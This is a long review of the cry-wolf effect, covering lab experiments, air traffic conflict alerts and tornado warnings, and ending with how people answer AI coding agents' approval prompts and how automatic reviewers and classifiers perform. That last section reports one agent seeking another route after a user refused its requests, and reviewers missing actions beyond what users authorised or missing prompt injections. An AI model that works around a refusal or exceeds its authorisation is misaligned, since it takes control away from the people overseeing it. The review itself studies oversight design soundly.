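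The most recent synthesis, Schuler's doctoral thesis *Navigating Imperfect Automation* (2024), combines earlier experiments in which people worked on two tasks. People more often followed alarms without checking as the PPV rose (slope 0.74), and more often trusted silence without checking as the NPV rose (slope 0.89). Checking seemed to fall faster for silence than for alarms as these values rose, though the difference could be due to chance. These slopes don't settle the dispute, because each relates a response only to its own predictive value. Testing for a cross-effect would require relating reliance on silence to the PPV while holding the NPV constant. In a new experiment with five groups of 25, Schuler found that participants adapted their responses to alarms and to silence independently.

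False alarms may weaken trust in silence only when people already have some reason to doubt it. This would reconcile the results, but no experiment has tested it directly. In the experiment with blurred digits, one green light in ten was wrong, and half the images contained a 3. In the chemical plant, the students who trusted the green lights despite many false alarms faced faults in only 5% of containers. Rare dangers are more like the chemical plant, because silence is then nearly always right. The students tested by Dixon and colleagues are an exception, because their aid's silence was never wrong, but preparation may explain their poor tracking.

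### Why false alarms might affect reliance

Dixon and colleagues suggest, as one explanation for their results, that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may think the system makes a lot of mistakes without distinguishing between kinds. But false alarms still affected reliance in the experiment with blurred digits, where both errors were equally easy to see because a light appeared on every trial and students learned each time whether they had been right. Wiczorek and colleagues acknowledge that people may still pay more attention to errors that follow a red light.

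False alarms may also do more harm than misses simply because alarms interrupt people. In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the group with false alarms heard 72 alarms and the group with misses heard eight, so some of the difference may come from the noise of the alarms. The researchers suggest repeating the experiment with equal numbers of interruptions. Interruption can't explain the results with the blurred digits either, because every group there saw the same number of lights. It could still add to the harm in cockpits and control rooms, where alarms are loud, unlike a coloured light on a screen.

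A general loss of trust would explain why false alarms make operators doubt a system's silence as well as its alarms. Doubt may even spread between devices. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* describes a theory in which operators treat several aids as one, so an unreliable aid lowers trust in those near it. But if misses also caused a general loss of trust, they should reduce compliance with alarms, and most of the experiments found that they did not.

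People may be more afraid of overlooking something than of acting needlessly. If so, any doubt about the system, whatever caused it, would first make them check for themselves when it gives no alarm. Wiczorek and Meyer, in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications*, tested this with 72 students and similar blurred images. After seeing an image for one second and getting the system's verdict, a student could give up two points to see it for three more seconds. A right answer earned ten points and a wrong one lost ten, so a second look was worthwhile if it cut the chance of a mistake by more than ten percentage points.

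Half the students were told they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, and the other half that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid. The points were the same in both versions. Some students had a system prone to false alarms (PPV 0.6, NPV 0.8), some had one prone to misses (PPV 0.8, NPV 0.6), and the rest had one with both values at 0.8.

The story made a difference only with the system prone to false alarms. Students using that system re-checked both kinds of verdict more than any other group when they thought they were looking for cancer, but re-checked less than any other group when they thought they were sorting tissue. With both predictive values at 0.8, students still re-checked "no target" verdicts more often than "target" verdicts. Wiczorek and Meyer take this as support for the idea that people fear missing something, but it may just be harder to be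 sure that a blurred picture contains no 3 than that it contains one.

If the effect of the story is real, false alarms reduce reliance most in dangerous work, which is where designers most want a sensitive threshold. The evidence for this is weak, because each combination of story and system had only 12 students and there was no reliable sign that the three systems affected the two kinds of verdict differently.

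### The reliability below which an aid does harm

In 2007, Wickens and Dixon proposed a simpler rule that does not distinguish false alarms from misses. They collected 35 results from 20 studies comparing people who had an imperfect aid with people who had none. According to Schuler, the benefit shrank with the aid's reliability (the share of all cases in which it is right), and below about 70% people did worse than they would have done alone.

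The limit below which an aid does harm is not very firm, and Wickens and Colcombe put it nearer 75%. Reliability accounted for 41% of the variation in results, so other differences between the studies mattered more. An aid that is right 80% of the time could do harm in one task while an aid at 60% helped in another. Much probably depends on how well people do alone. The students Dixon and colleagues tested had a d′ of 3.03 without an aid, so they were much better detectors than either imperfect aid and had little to gain from one.

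A bigger problem is that reliability depends on the base rate. In the example of the AI agent, the detector is right about 90% of the time at the sensitive threshold and 98.7% at the strict one. An agent that never asked anyone would be right 99% of the time. All three pass the test easily, and the agent that never asks scores highest even though it would catch no problems. Analysts at the FAA, the American aviation regulator, had a similar difficulty when they looked for an accuracy standard for software that predicts conflicts between aircraft. The software's accuracy came out very high or very low depending on how they analysed it.

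The rule makes more sense as a statement about discriminability. If events occur in half of all cases and the threshold lies midway between the curves, a detector with 70% reliability has a d′ of about 1.05 and one with 75% reliability has a d′ of about 1.35, so both are weak. The agent's detector, with a d′ of 2.93, would be right about 93% of the time under the same conditions. It can still cause the cry-wolf effect when events are rare, since 91% of its alerts at the sensitive threshold are false.

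### An experiment that could settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would vary false alarms and misses separately, with events rare enough to resemble real dangers. Four groups would be enough to start with, combining few or many false alarms with few or many misses. A higher false-alarm rate slightly lowers the negative predictive value (NPV) when the detector also misses events, so the researchers would have to adjust the number of misses to keep it the same. They could equalise interruptions by adding neutral sounds that need no response. They could also tell participants about every miss shortly after it happened, so that both errors were equally easy to notice.

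Reliance should be measured by how often people look at the underlying data while the system is silent. Those data should be useless for judging the next alarm, for instance because they change completely when it sounds, so that people have no reason to look at them in preparation. If people who got many false alarms still looked more often, even though the silence meant they didn't need to, false alarms would clearly be damaging reliance. Detecting a difference of half a standard deviation would take about 64 people in each group, eight times as many as Dixon and colleagues had.

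The size of the effect matters more to a designer than whether it exists. The same experiment could pay participants both for their other work and for detecting events, with a miss costing them far more than a false alarm, and compare total earnings at several thresholds. That would show whether the extra checking caused by false alarms uses up the time that fewer misses are supposed to save.

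## Whether the cry-wolf effect appears outside the laboratory

Most participants in the experiments were students who used an unfamiliar alarm for a single session and lost a few points if they ignored a true alert. Air traffic controllers work with the same alerts for years, watch the traffic themselves and know that a mistake could kill hundreds of people. A family that hears a tornado warning also has a lot at stake but has no training and may not hear another warning for months.

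### Conflict alerts at five radar facilities

A conflict alert appears on a controller's radar display when software predicts a loss of separation, meaning that two aircraft are about to come closer than the rules allow. American controllers have to assess every alert without delay and take appropriate action. Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007), in *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, explain that the alert threshold is low as a fail-safe. The software also projects aircraft forward without knowing their flight plans, so it can raise an alert just before one of them makes a planned turn.

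Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, looked for a cry-wolf effect in the radar tracks around 497 conflict alerts at five US facilities. They counted an alert as true if it warned of a pending loss of separation, which made 47% of the alerts false. They counted a change in trajectory on the radar tracks as a response. Controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss true alerts or to respond to them late, and aircraft there did not lose separation more often.

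A journal version, *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009), covers 495 alerts, of which 45% were false, ranging from 28% to 58% across facilities. Facilities with more false alerts had more unanswered alerts in total, but the researchers found no evidence that the unanswered alerts were true ones. Controllers who can tell true alerts from false ones would produce this pattern. If they answered every true alert and no false ones, they would ignore 28% of alerts at one facility and 58% at another without neglecting a conflict.

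Controllers also often changed an aircraft's path before the alert appeared, which means they were looking for conflicts in parallel with the alarm, not just responding to it. A controller and an alarm working in parallel miss a conflict only if neither detects it.

The one exception was that controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts when a conflict was hard to visualise from the aircraft's paths. Controllers most need the alert in these cases, because they are least able to spot the conflict themselves. Wickens and colleagues saw no need to change the alert's algorithms substantially, but suggested that the system could give more help with such conflicts.

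#### What five facilities can show

The study could easily have missed a moderate cry-wolf effect. It covered only five facilities, so the correlation between the false-alarm share and the response rate would have to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant. Comparing individual alerts makes an effect only somewhat easier to detect. About 260 of the alerts were true, or roughly 50 per facility. If controllers left a quarter of true alerts unanswered, the response rates at two facilities would have to differ by about 16 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

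The radar study is unlikely to have missed a cry-wolf effect as large as the one in the simulated chemical plant. In that simulation, the response rate roughly doubled as the PPV rose from 0.5 to 0.7, and the PPVs in the radar data ranged from 0.42 to 0.72. If controllers had behaved like the students in the simulation, their response rates would have differed greatly between facilities.

Facilities also differ in traffic, staffing and airspace. A facility with complicated traffic may have both more false alerts and more vigilant controllers, which would hide a cry-wolf effect. A comparison between the five facilities would also miss the effect if years of false alerts had made controllers equally slow at all of them.

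Trajectory changes are also an imperfect measure of response. Allendoerfer and colleagues listened to radio recordings and found that when controllers responded to a conflict, they told the pilot about the other traffic in 91% of cases but told the pilot to change the flight path in only about a third. A radar track would not show that traffic information, so controllers may have responded well to some of the alerts that looked unanswered.

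### Alerts that get no response

The FAA commissioned the study by Allendoerfer and colleagues after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in early 2006. In both cases, controllers seemed not to have seen, heard or properly responded to an alert. The researchers matched alerts to recordings of what controllers said to pilots and to one another. Besides conflict alerts, they examined minimum safe altitude warnings, which appear when an aircraft is about to fly too low over terrain or obstacles. Below, "en route" centres handle traffic between airports, and "terminal" facilities handle traffic near them.

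| | En route, conflict | En route, low altitude | Terminal, conflict | Terminal, low altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts examined | 231 | 46 | 376 | 132 |
| Alerts with no response | 62% | 91% | 44% | 61% |
| Aircraft on military, training or other special flights | 52% | 85% | 43% | 13% |
| Alerts estimated to be unnecessary | 87% | 97% | 81% | 87% |

The second row is weak evidence of a severe cry-wolf effect, because there were other reasons for controllers not to respond. The special flights in the third row had usually arranged their paths with controllers beforehand, so no response was needed. Other alerts disappeared before anyone could have acted on them. Nearly a third of en-route conflict alerts lasted 12 seconds or less, whereas the researchers estimate that a controller, pilot and aircraft need at least 20 seconds in total to react. Some aircraft were also talking to a different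 controller when the alert appeared.

Allendoerfer and colleagues classed an unanswered alert as a nuisance if it was not followed by an operational error, which is an official breach of the separation rules. The widely quoted figures of 62% and 91% are therefore in effect non-response rates, and they can't show whether controllers were right not to respond to a particular alert. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) gives the same four percentages, so it is not independent confirmation.

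The higher estimates in the last row also count alerts that came after the controller had already acted. Of the aircraft in conflict alerts that got a response, 67% got it before the alert. Controllers did not respond to 62% of en-route alerts. Applying the 67% to the other 38% adds about 25 percentage points, for a total of about 87%.

The percentages may not hold for ordinary traffic either. At each facility, the researchers mostly chose the sector and hour with the most alerts. Of the 46 en-route low-altitude warnings, 40 came from two centres, Atlanta and Salt Lake City.

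Response times are equally hard to interpret. When a controller's first response came after the conflict alert, the median delay was 78 seconds for mentioning the traffic and 88 seconds for issuing an instruction. Controllers may wait to see whether a conflict resolves itself, because changing one aircraft's path adds work and can create new conflicts, so these delays are weaker evidence of distrust than they would be in a laboratory. In three cases where the instruction was clearly a response to the conflict, the median delay was four seconds.

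The same problem affects figures from other workplaces. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite a study in which anaesthetists responded to only 3.4% of operating-room alarms. Without knowing how many of the alarms required action, we can't tell how many true ones the anaesthetists neglected.

#### Accidents after unanswered alerts

The best evidence that controllers neglect true alerts comes from accidents. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, identified 11 investigations between 2002 and 2006 in which controllers did not see or hear an alert, or did not respond to it appropriately. Allendoerfer and colleagues think desensitisation may have contributed. But a controller can also miss an alert because it is too quiet or she is looking elsewhere, and a list of accidents leaves out the occasions when controllers responded well.

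By contrast, none of the 1,573 conflict alerts in the FAA sample led to an operational error, but that result is statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 500. The facilities that provided data recorded 36,705 conflict alerts in roughly a week, counting only the two busiest hours of each day at en-route centres. At one error per 500 alerts, that week would have included about 70 errors. Serious failures are likely to be much rarer than that, so even a large sample of ordinary alerts could easily contain none.

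### When almost every alert is false

Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness*, describe a far less reliable system. Over 11 months in 2023, controllers of upper airspace in West Africa received 315 short-term conflict alerts, about one a day. Three experienced controllers checked how many aircraft each alert involved and whether those aircraft were closer than the minimum separation. They judged 313 of the alerts false, or 99.4%, although the paper gives 99.9% in its summary and 99.99% in its results.

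Most of the false alerts, 229 of them, occurred because the software mistook one aircraft for two when the aircraft's radar position did not match the position it broadcast. Another 29 alerts involved no real aircraft. Of the 57 alerts that involved two aircraft, only two met the criteria for an alert.

The researchers also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said the false alerts increased their workload, and ten said the false alerts reduced their awareness of the traffic. When asked how they usually responded, 19 said they analysed an alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they inhibited the alerts because there were so many.

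Surprisingly many controllers said they still checked an alert that was true only twice in 11 months. Checking is probably quick, since a controller can often see at a glance that the "conflict" is one aircraft with two labels. But controllers may have overstated how often they checked, and two true alerts are far too few to measure whether they had become slower to respond. No incident occurred, perhaps because controllers had other, more reliable tools that warned them of conflicts earlier.

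### When an organisation turns the alert off

An organisation that inhibits an alert removes it for everyone, whereas a controller who does so affects only her own work. On 6 August 1997, a Korean Air Boeing 747 flew into a hill on its approach to Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The radar facility there had a minimum safe altitude warning, but the FAA had inhibited it because of nuisance alerts. According to the NTSB's accident report of 2000, the inhibited area extended 54 nautical miles from the radar, so the warning worked only in a ring one mile wide.

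Investigators calculated that the original system would have warned the controller 64 seconds before impact. Allendoerfer and colleagues later estimated that a response needs at least 20 seconds. The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the crew's poor execution and monitoring of the approach. It listed the FAA's decision to inhibit the warning and its poor management of the system as contributing factors.

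The controller had no alert to ignore, so this was not a cry-wolf effect in the usual sense. The result was the same, but a laboratory experiment would never reveal it because participants can't switch the alarm off for good. Staff can also suppress alarms less officially. Allendoerfer and colleagues mention an accident investigation that found a low-altitude warning speaker muffled with paper and masking tape.

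The warning would have worked if the FAA had left it alone, as supporters of a sensitive threshold can point out. But a designer who expects people to tolerate any number of false alarms has to consider what those people will do if they won't tolerate them. Inhibiting the warning was also a bad way to reduce false alarms, because it removed every true warning within the inhibited area, whereas a higher threshold would have kept the warnings of the clearest dangers.

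The NTSB later recommended smaller inhibited areas. Allendoerfer and colleagues argue that controllers need better ways to suppress nuisance alerts, and propose something like a snooze button. A suppressed alert would return if the situation continued for, say, 20 seconds or became more urgent, and controllers could not suppress an alert that was urgent when it first appeared.

Requiring people to pass on false alerts has its own drawbacks. In one exchange that the researchers transcribed, a pilot asked why he kept getting low-altitude alerts on a correctly flown approach. The controller replied that someone had set the wrong altitudes in the system, but that controllers were "required to give it". The procedure ensured that controllers responded to every alert, but the pilot learned that the warning meant little.

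### Tornado warnings

Until about 2009, most research on hurricanes, floods and other hazards had found that false alarms made little difference to how people responded. One might expect a stronger cry-wolf effect among the public than among controllers, because members of the public rarely have a controller's skill or information, and about three in four American tornado warnings are false.

Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, challenged this with records of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after the economists adjusted for factors such as tornado strength and warning lead time. Casualties are the outcome that matters most, but the records don't show who took shelter. Areas with many false alarms may also have storms that are harder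 to predict and more dangerous in ways the model did not account for.

In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015) conducted 804 telephone interviews within weeks of 17 storms or warnings between 2008 and 2010, asking people what they had done. They compared the answers with each county's actual false-alarm share over three years and with how frequent respondents thought false alarms were, on a scale from 1 to 10.

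People were less likely to protect themselves in counties where a larger share of warnings were false. An increase of ten percentage points in that share went with an estimated 18% lower odds of taking any action and 39% lower odds of taking shelter rather than doing nothing. How often people thought false alarms happened made no reliable difference, and it was not reliably related to the actual share after controlling for other factors. Almost two-thirds of respondents rated the frequency of false alarms at 1 or 2 out of 10, although more than half of warnings were false in most of the counties.

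If people ignore warnings because they have learned that most are false, their beliefs about false alarms should predict their behaviour. If they don't, experience may be affecting people without their keeping count, or the survey question may have measured belief poorly. Respondents disagreed about what "false alarm" means. About 41% described it as a reasonable warning of something that did not happen, 35% as an unjustified warning, and 7% as a test or malfunction. The National Weather Service doesn't announce which of its warnings were false, so people have to judge from what they see and hear.

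People's responses may also have differed between counties for other reasons. The study covered 17 events, so the actual false-alarm share could take at most 17 different values, however many people the researchers interviewed. The events ranged from false alarms to violent tornadoes, but the model did not include storm strength. If the worst storms struck counties with fewer false alarms, people there would have had better reason to shelter. The response rate was only 11%, partly because interviewers called for just two weeks after each event.

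#### A larger survey with different results

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,100 residents of the southeastern United States online in 2016. The actual share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether the person had taken protective action. People who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to have acted, which is the opposite of the cry-wolf effect.

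It seems unlikely that false alarms made people more careful. People who thought that warnings were accurate were also more likely to act, which suggests that interest in the weather may explain the link between false alarms and taking shelter. Those who follow the weather closely may notice more false alarms, value the warnings more and take shelter more often.

The survey found no effect of the actual share of false warnings, but this result is also less informative than the survey's size suggests. The average share was about 88%, so most respondents lived where nearly all warnings were false. About 30% lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. Some of those counties may have had only a few warnings, so a share of 100% could be largely due to chance. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how people respond when most warnings are true.

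| Study | Higher actual false-alarm share | Higher perceived frequency of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Simmons and Sutter | More deaths and injuries | Not measured |
| Trainor and colleagues | Less protective action | No reliable difference |
| Lim and colleagues | No reliable difference | More protective action |

Other studies don't resolve the disagreement. According to Lim and colleagues, Jauernic and Van Den Broeke found in 2017 that people who perceived more false alarms were less likely to seek shelter. Lindell and colleagues found only a weak, unreliable link between people's experience of false alarms and whether they expected to shelter at once. Ripberger and colleagues found that both false alarms and missed tornadoes reduced trust in the National Weather Service, and with it people's stated intention to respond to future warnings. People may not respond to a real warning the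 way they say they would.

The road-salting experiment by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) avoids the problem of comparing different counties, because the researchers set the share of false alarms. Participants followed the advice less when more of it was false. Lim and colleagues nevertheless cite the experiment as evidence against a false-alarm effect, because lowering the share did not significantly improve compliance. Both findings are compatible with a modest effect that is not always detectable when the share of false alarms changes only slightly.

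#### The effect of a higher threshold

The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that American forecasters began to require stronger evidence before issuing a tornado warning, while their skill stayed the same. Between 2011 and 2015, the share of warnings that were false alarms fell from 73% to 70%, but the share of tornadoes that had a warning fell from 75% to 58%.

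If each tornado gets at most one warning, forecasters issued about 67 fewer false warnings and missed 17 more tornadoes for every 100 tornadoes. For as many people to shelter as before, the share who shelter after a true warning would have to rise by 29%, for example from 50% to almost 65%.

A fall of three percentage points in the false-alarm share is very unlikely to achieve that. Even if the whole association that Trainor and colleagues found with sheltering were causal, a response rate of 50% would rise only to about 54%. People would then shelter from about 31 tornadoes in every 100, down from 37 or 38. The change therefore looks like a mistake as a way to get more people into shelter, although Simmons told the newspaper that reducing false alarms had merit, and it does spare people needless trips to the basement.

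### Why controllers and the public may respond differently

The settings differ in several ways that should affect compliance.

| | Air traffic controllers | Households under a tornado warning | Students in the chemical plant, without a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Professional training and years of practice | Usually none | A short practice session |
| Independent information | Radar display, flight plans and radio contact | The sky, broadcasts and neighbours | None |
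| Other work | Often heavy, but closely related to the alert | Varies, usually unrelated | A separate ordering task |
| Effort of responding | A glance, then perhaps a radio call | Stopping everything to shelter, or leaving a mobile home | A couple of clicks |

Independent information probably matters most, because it lets a controller ignore false alerts without neglecting true ones. Studies in which people cannot check the alarms are therefore a poor guide to how controllers behave, except perhaps when a conflict is hard to visualise.

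Adding a third task made students stop checking improbable alarms. Workload affects controllers differently because they are busy watching the same aircraft that the alerts concern. Tower controllers may be more vulnerable to the cry-wolf effect because they often look away from their screens.

For the public, the effort of responding may matter more. Officials advise people in houses to shelter where they are, but people in mobile homes have to go somewhere safer. If false alarms reduce compliance because responding doesn't seem worth the trouble, the effect should be strongest among people in mobile homes, who are also in the most danger. Comparing the two groups within the same county would test this, because both would have received the same warnings.

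### Field data that would settle the dispute

For air traffic control, the best test would be to change the alert's threshold at some sectors and not others, in random order, and follow the same controllers before and after. Researchers would project the aircraft's original paths to decide which alerts were true. They would exclude cases in which controllers had already acted, and compare how often and how quickly controllers responded to the rest, by radio or by moving an aircraft. They would also need to record where controllers looked, to see whether they had noticed an alert and chosen to wait.

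Detecting a fall in responses from 95% to 90% would take about 430 such true alerts at each threshold. If half of all alerts are true and controllers have already acted on two-thirds of those, a study would need around 2,600 alerts per threshold. This is feasible, since the five en-route centres in the FAA sample recorded almost 15,000 conflict alerts in 68 hours of busy traffic. Judging each alert and matching it to the recordings would take far more work than collecting the alerts.

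Researchers could study the effect of false tornado warnings without issuing them at random. They could compare people who live just inside the boundary of a false warning with people who live just outside it, since the two groups are probably similar. If both groups later receive the same true warning, a difference in the share who take shelter would be good evidence of the effect of one more false alarm. Phone location data could show who left a mobile home, but researchers would still have to ask people whether they went down to the basement.

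## How people answer an AI agent's requests for approval

A developer who supervises a coding agent may get dozens of requests for approval a day, much as an air traffic controller gets conflict alerts. She usually understands the work, but she may be busy with something else while the agent runs, and the request may show only a command whose effects she can't see.

The four outcomes apply to these requests as they did in the worked example. A false alarm is a request to which the person had nothing to add. The main difference is what disregarding a request means.

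### Approving without reading

Disregarding an alarm means doing nothing, but an agent's task stalls until someone answers its request, so people who disregard the request usually click "approve".

| What the person does | If the action is harmful | If the action is harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the request and decides | She can stop it | She loses the time it takes to read |
| Approves without reading | It goes ahead | She loses a second or two |
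| Never answers | It doesn't happen, but the task stalls | The task stalls for no reason |

Approving a harmful action without reading the request has the same result as a miss, except that the record shows a person's authorisation. Any cry-wolf effect also cannot be seen in the record. Manzey and colleagues could count the alarms their students left unanswered, but a log of approvals looks the same whether or not anyone read the requests. Compliance with an approval request therefore has to mean more than answering it: the person must read the request and decide whether to approve it.

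Some designs don't make the agent wait for approval. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched a playback of a web agent's actions, and letting the playback continue counted as approval. Someone who stopped paying attention would approve every action without clicking anything.

Unlike an ordinary alarm, an AI agent may look for another way to do what the operator has just refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, quotes one who refused several requests, after which the agent tried another approach. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the agent still respected the boundary.

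Clarifying questions differ from approval requests because the user has to supply information. If an agent asks which of two databases she meant, she can't answer by clicking "approve". In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, 35% of the stops Claude Code made on its own were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, and only 11% were to get approval or confirmation. Evidence that people approve commands carelessly doesn't show that they answer clarifying questions the same way.

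### What the 93% figure shows

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's account of how it built auto mode. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97% and suggests that many users click through by reflex.

That may be true, but an approval rate can't show it. Suppose that a share $b$ of requests deserve refusal, that the person catches a share $c$ of those, and that she also refuses a share $f$ of the harmless ones. Her approval rate is

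$$(1-b)(1-f) + b\,(1-c)$$

A careful reviewer can easily have a high approval rate. If 1% of requests deserve refusal and a reviewer refuses 2% of the harmless ones, she approves 97.0% of all requests when she catches every bad one and 98.0% when she catches none. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has an automatic reviewer that approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Yet Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that it refused 90% of a synthetic set of actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

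Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, a higher rate than for commands. They may read plans more carefully, but plans are also more likely to need changes, so the rates would probably differ even if users read both equally carefully.

The share of known-bad requests that people catch is a better measure. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. They refused 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. The auto-mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

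Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This looks like a cry-wolf effect, but Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If the timing was not random, the testers who had answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The test probably exaggerates how careless people are with their own work, because the testers had no code or data of their own at risk. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. It does not report how often testers refused harmless commands, so it is unclear whether they approved dangerous ones because they weren't reading or because they were reluctant to refuse. Still, the commands were clearly dangerous, and testers caught only one in seven, so even a large improvement would leave many approved.

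A person would also have added little as a second check on the classifier. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier blocked but only 5% of the 116 it missed. If testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the share caught would have risen from 89.0% to 89.6%. In Elvers and Elrif's experiment, a person similarly added least when she and the alarm used the same information.

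Many users have turned off some or all of the prompts. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had created a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. The FAA responded the same way at Guam, although here each user makes the decision alone.

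*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that how users reviewed actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had turned on automatic approval. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effects clear. For example, approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever the script contains. The reports can't show how often automatic approval leads to damage, because they leave out sessions in which no files were damaged.

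### From approving each step to interrupting

Users with more experience approve fewer individual steps. In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.)

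Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. These users rely more on the agent's silence, but they also look for problems themselves, as the air traffic controllers did.

The increase in interruptions is weaker evidence of vigilance than it seems. Users who are asked to approve every step can stop the agent by refusing a request, so they have less need to interrupt it. Users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32% of interruptions, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users at the start.

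People can interrupt an agent only if they notice a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested whether 36 people noticed defects while completing programming tasks with an agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that passed the automatic checks, and sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail. Participants readily noticed the defects that failed the checks but often missed those that passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others saw evidence of the defect but misinterpreted it.

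The failed checks worked as an alarm, and people wrongly took the absence of one to mean the code was sound. The experiment involved faulty code, and dangerous actions may be easier or harder to notice. Still, it suggests that watching an agent is a poor substitute for a request for approval when the problem leaves no visible sign.

### Automatic approval

Developers of coding agents now try to avoid most approval prompts rather than get people to read them. One method is a sandbox, where the agent can work freely but can't, for example, reach the network or change files outside the project. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions by Codex at OpenAI. The sandbox contained 9,280 of them, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a user. An automatic reviewer checked those 720 instead, approving 713 and refusing seven. The agent found a safer way to continue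 after four of the refusals, and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

If those seven were the only actions that needed a person, 99% of the manual prompts would have been false alarms. When users see too many routine requests, OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation advises them to widen the sandbox for safe work first, rather than teach the reviewer to approve the requests.

Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit project files without a check, and a classifier judges riskier actions. Anthropic began making auto mode the default on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

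The companies have published these error rates:

| Approver | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions beyond what the user authorised | Missed 17% |
| | 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Missed 5.7% |
| | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | Missed 11% |
| | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic employees' agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
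| Codex Auto-review | Synthetic actions beyond what the user wanted | Missed 9.7% |
| | Synthetic prompt injections | Missed 0.7% |
| | Real requests to act outside the sandbox | Refused 0.9% |

A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the agent reads. The 0.7% figure covers three kinds of attack. It rises to 9.8% when destructive deletions and data tampering are included, although OpenAI considers most of the additional misses not serious enough to block. The table can't show which system is better, because each company tested its own product on different cases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about agent security, wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate results on prompt injection.

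In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. A user who says "clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwrite a shared history. Asking the user would help most in these cases, because only she knows what she meant. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 such requests, where the aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. They found that such systems missed some actions that needed approval, according to Yan (2026) in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

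An approver can also do better if it sees what a command does. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a routine clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file that the command calls. Their system, Caper, runs each command in a sandbox, summarises the effects for a language model, and undoes the command if the model rejects it.

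The researchers tested Caper on 102 tasks that involved a tool with hidden harmful behaviour, each paired with an identical task in which the tool was harmless. With Caper, harm occurred in 7.8% of the dangerous tasks, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems, and only one of the harmless tasks was blocked. Approvers that saw only the text tended to block both tasks in a pair. Showing the model a prediction of the effects reduced harm but not false blocks, whereas showing it the observed effects reduced both. The gain therefore came from better discrimination between harmful and harmless actions rather than a stricter threshold. But Caper can't undo effects outside its sandbox, and the researchers built the benchmark themselves. They also didn't test whether human reviewers would benefit from the same summary of effects.

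### Whether fewer prompts get more attention

If people ignore requests because most are unnecessary, they should read more carefully once an automatic approver has removed the harmless ones. Some evidence on this comes from Yan's experiment, in which 113 participants, none of whom worked in the software industry, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were needed for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions or buying a lounge pass.

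One group decided whether to approve each action. Another decided only on the ten actions a model had not already approved, which included all seven unauthorised ones. A third group set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, then decided on the actions their rules left open.

| | Prompts per person | Share of prompts about unauthorised actions | Unauthorised actions approved, when asked | Unauthorised actions blocked overall |
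|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 18 | 39% | 40% | 60% |
| After a model's review | 10 | 70% | 46% | 54% |
| Under the user's own rules | 10.9 | 52% | 67% | 40% |

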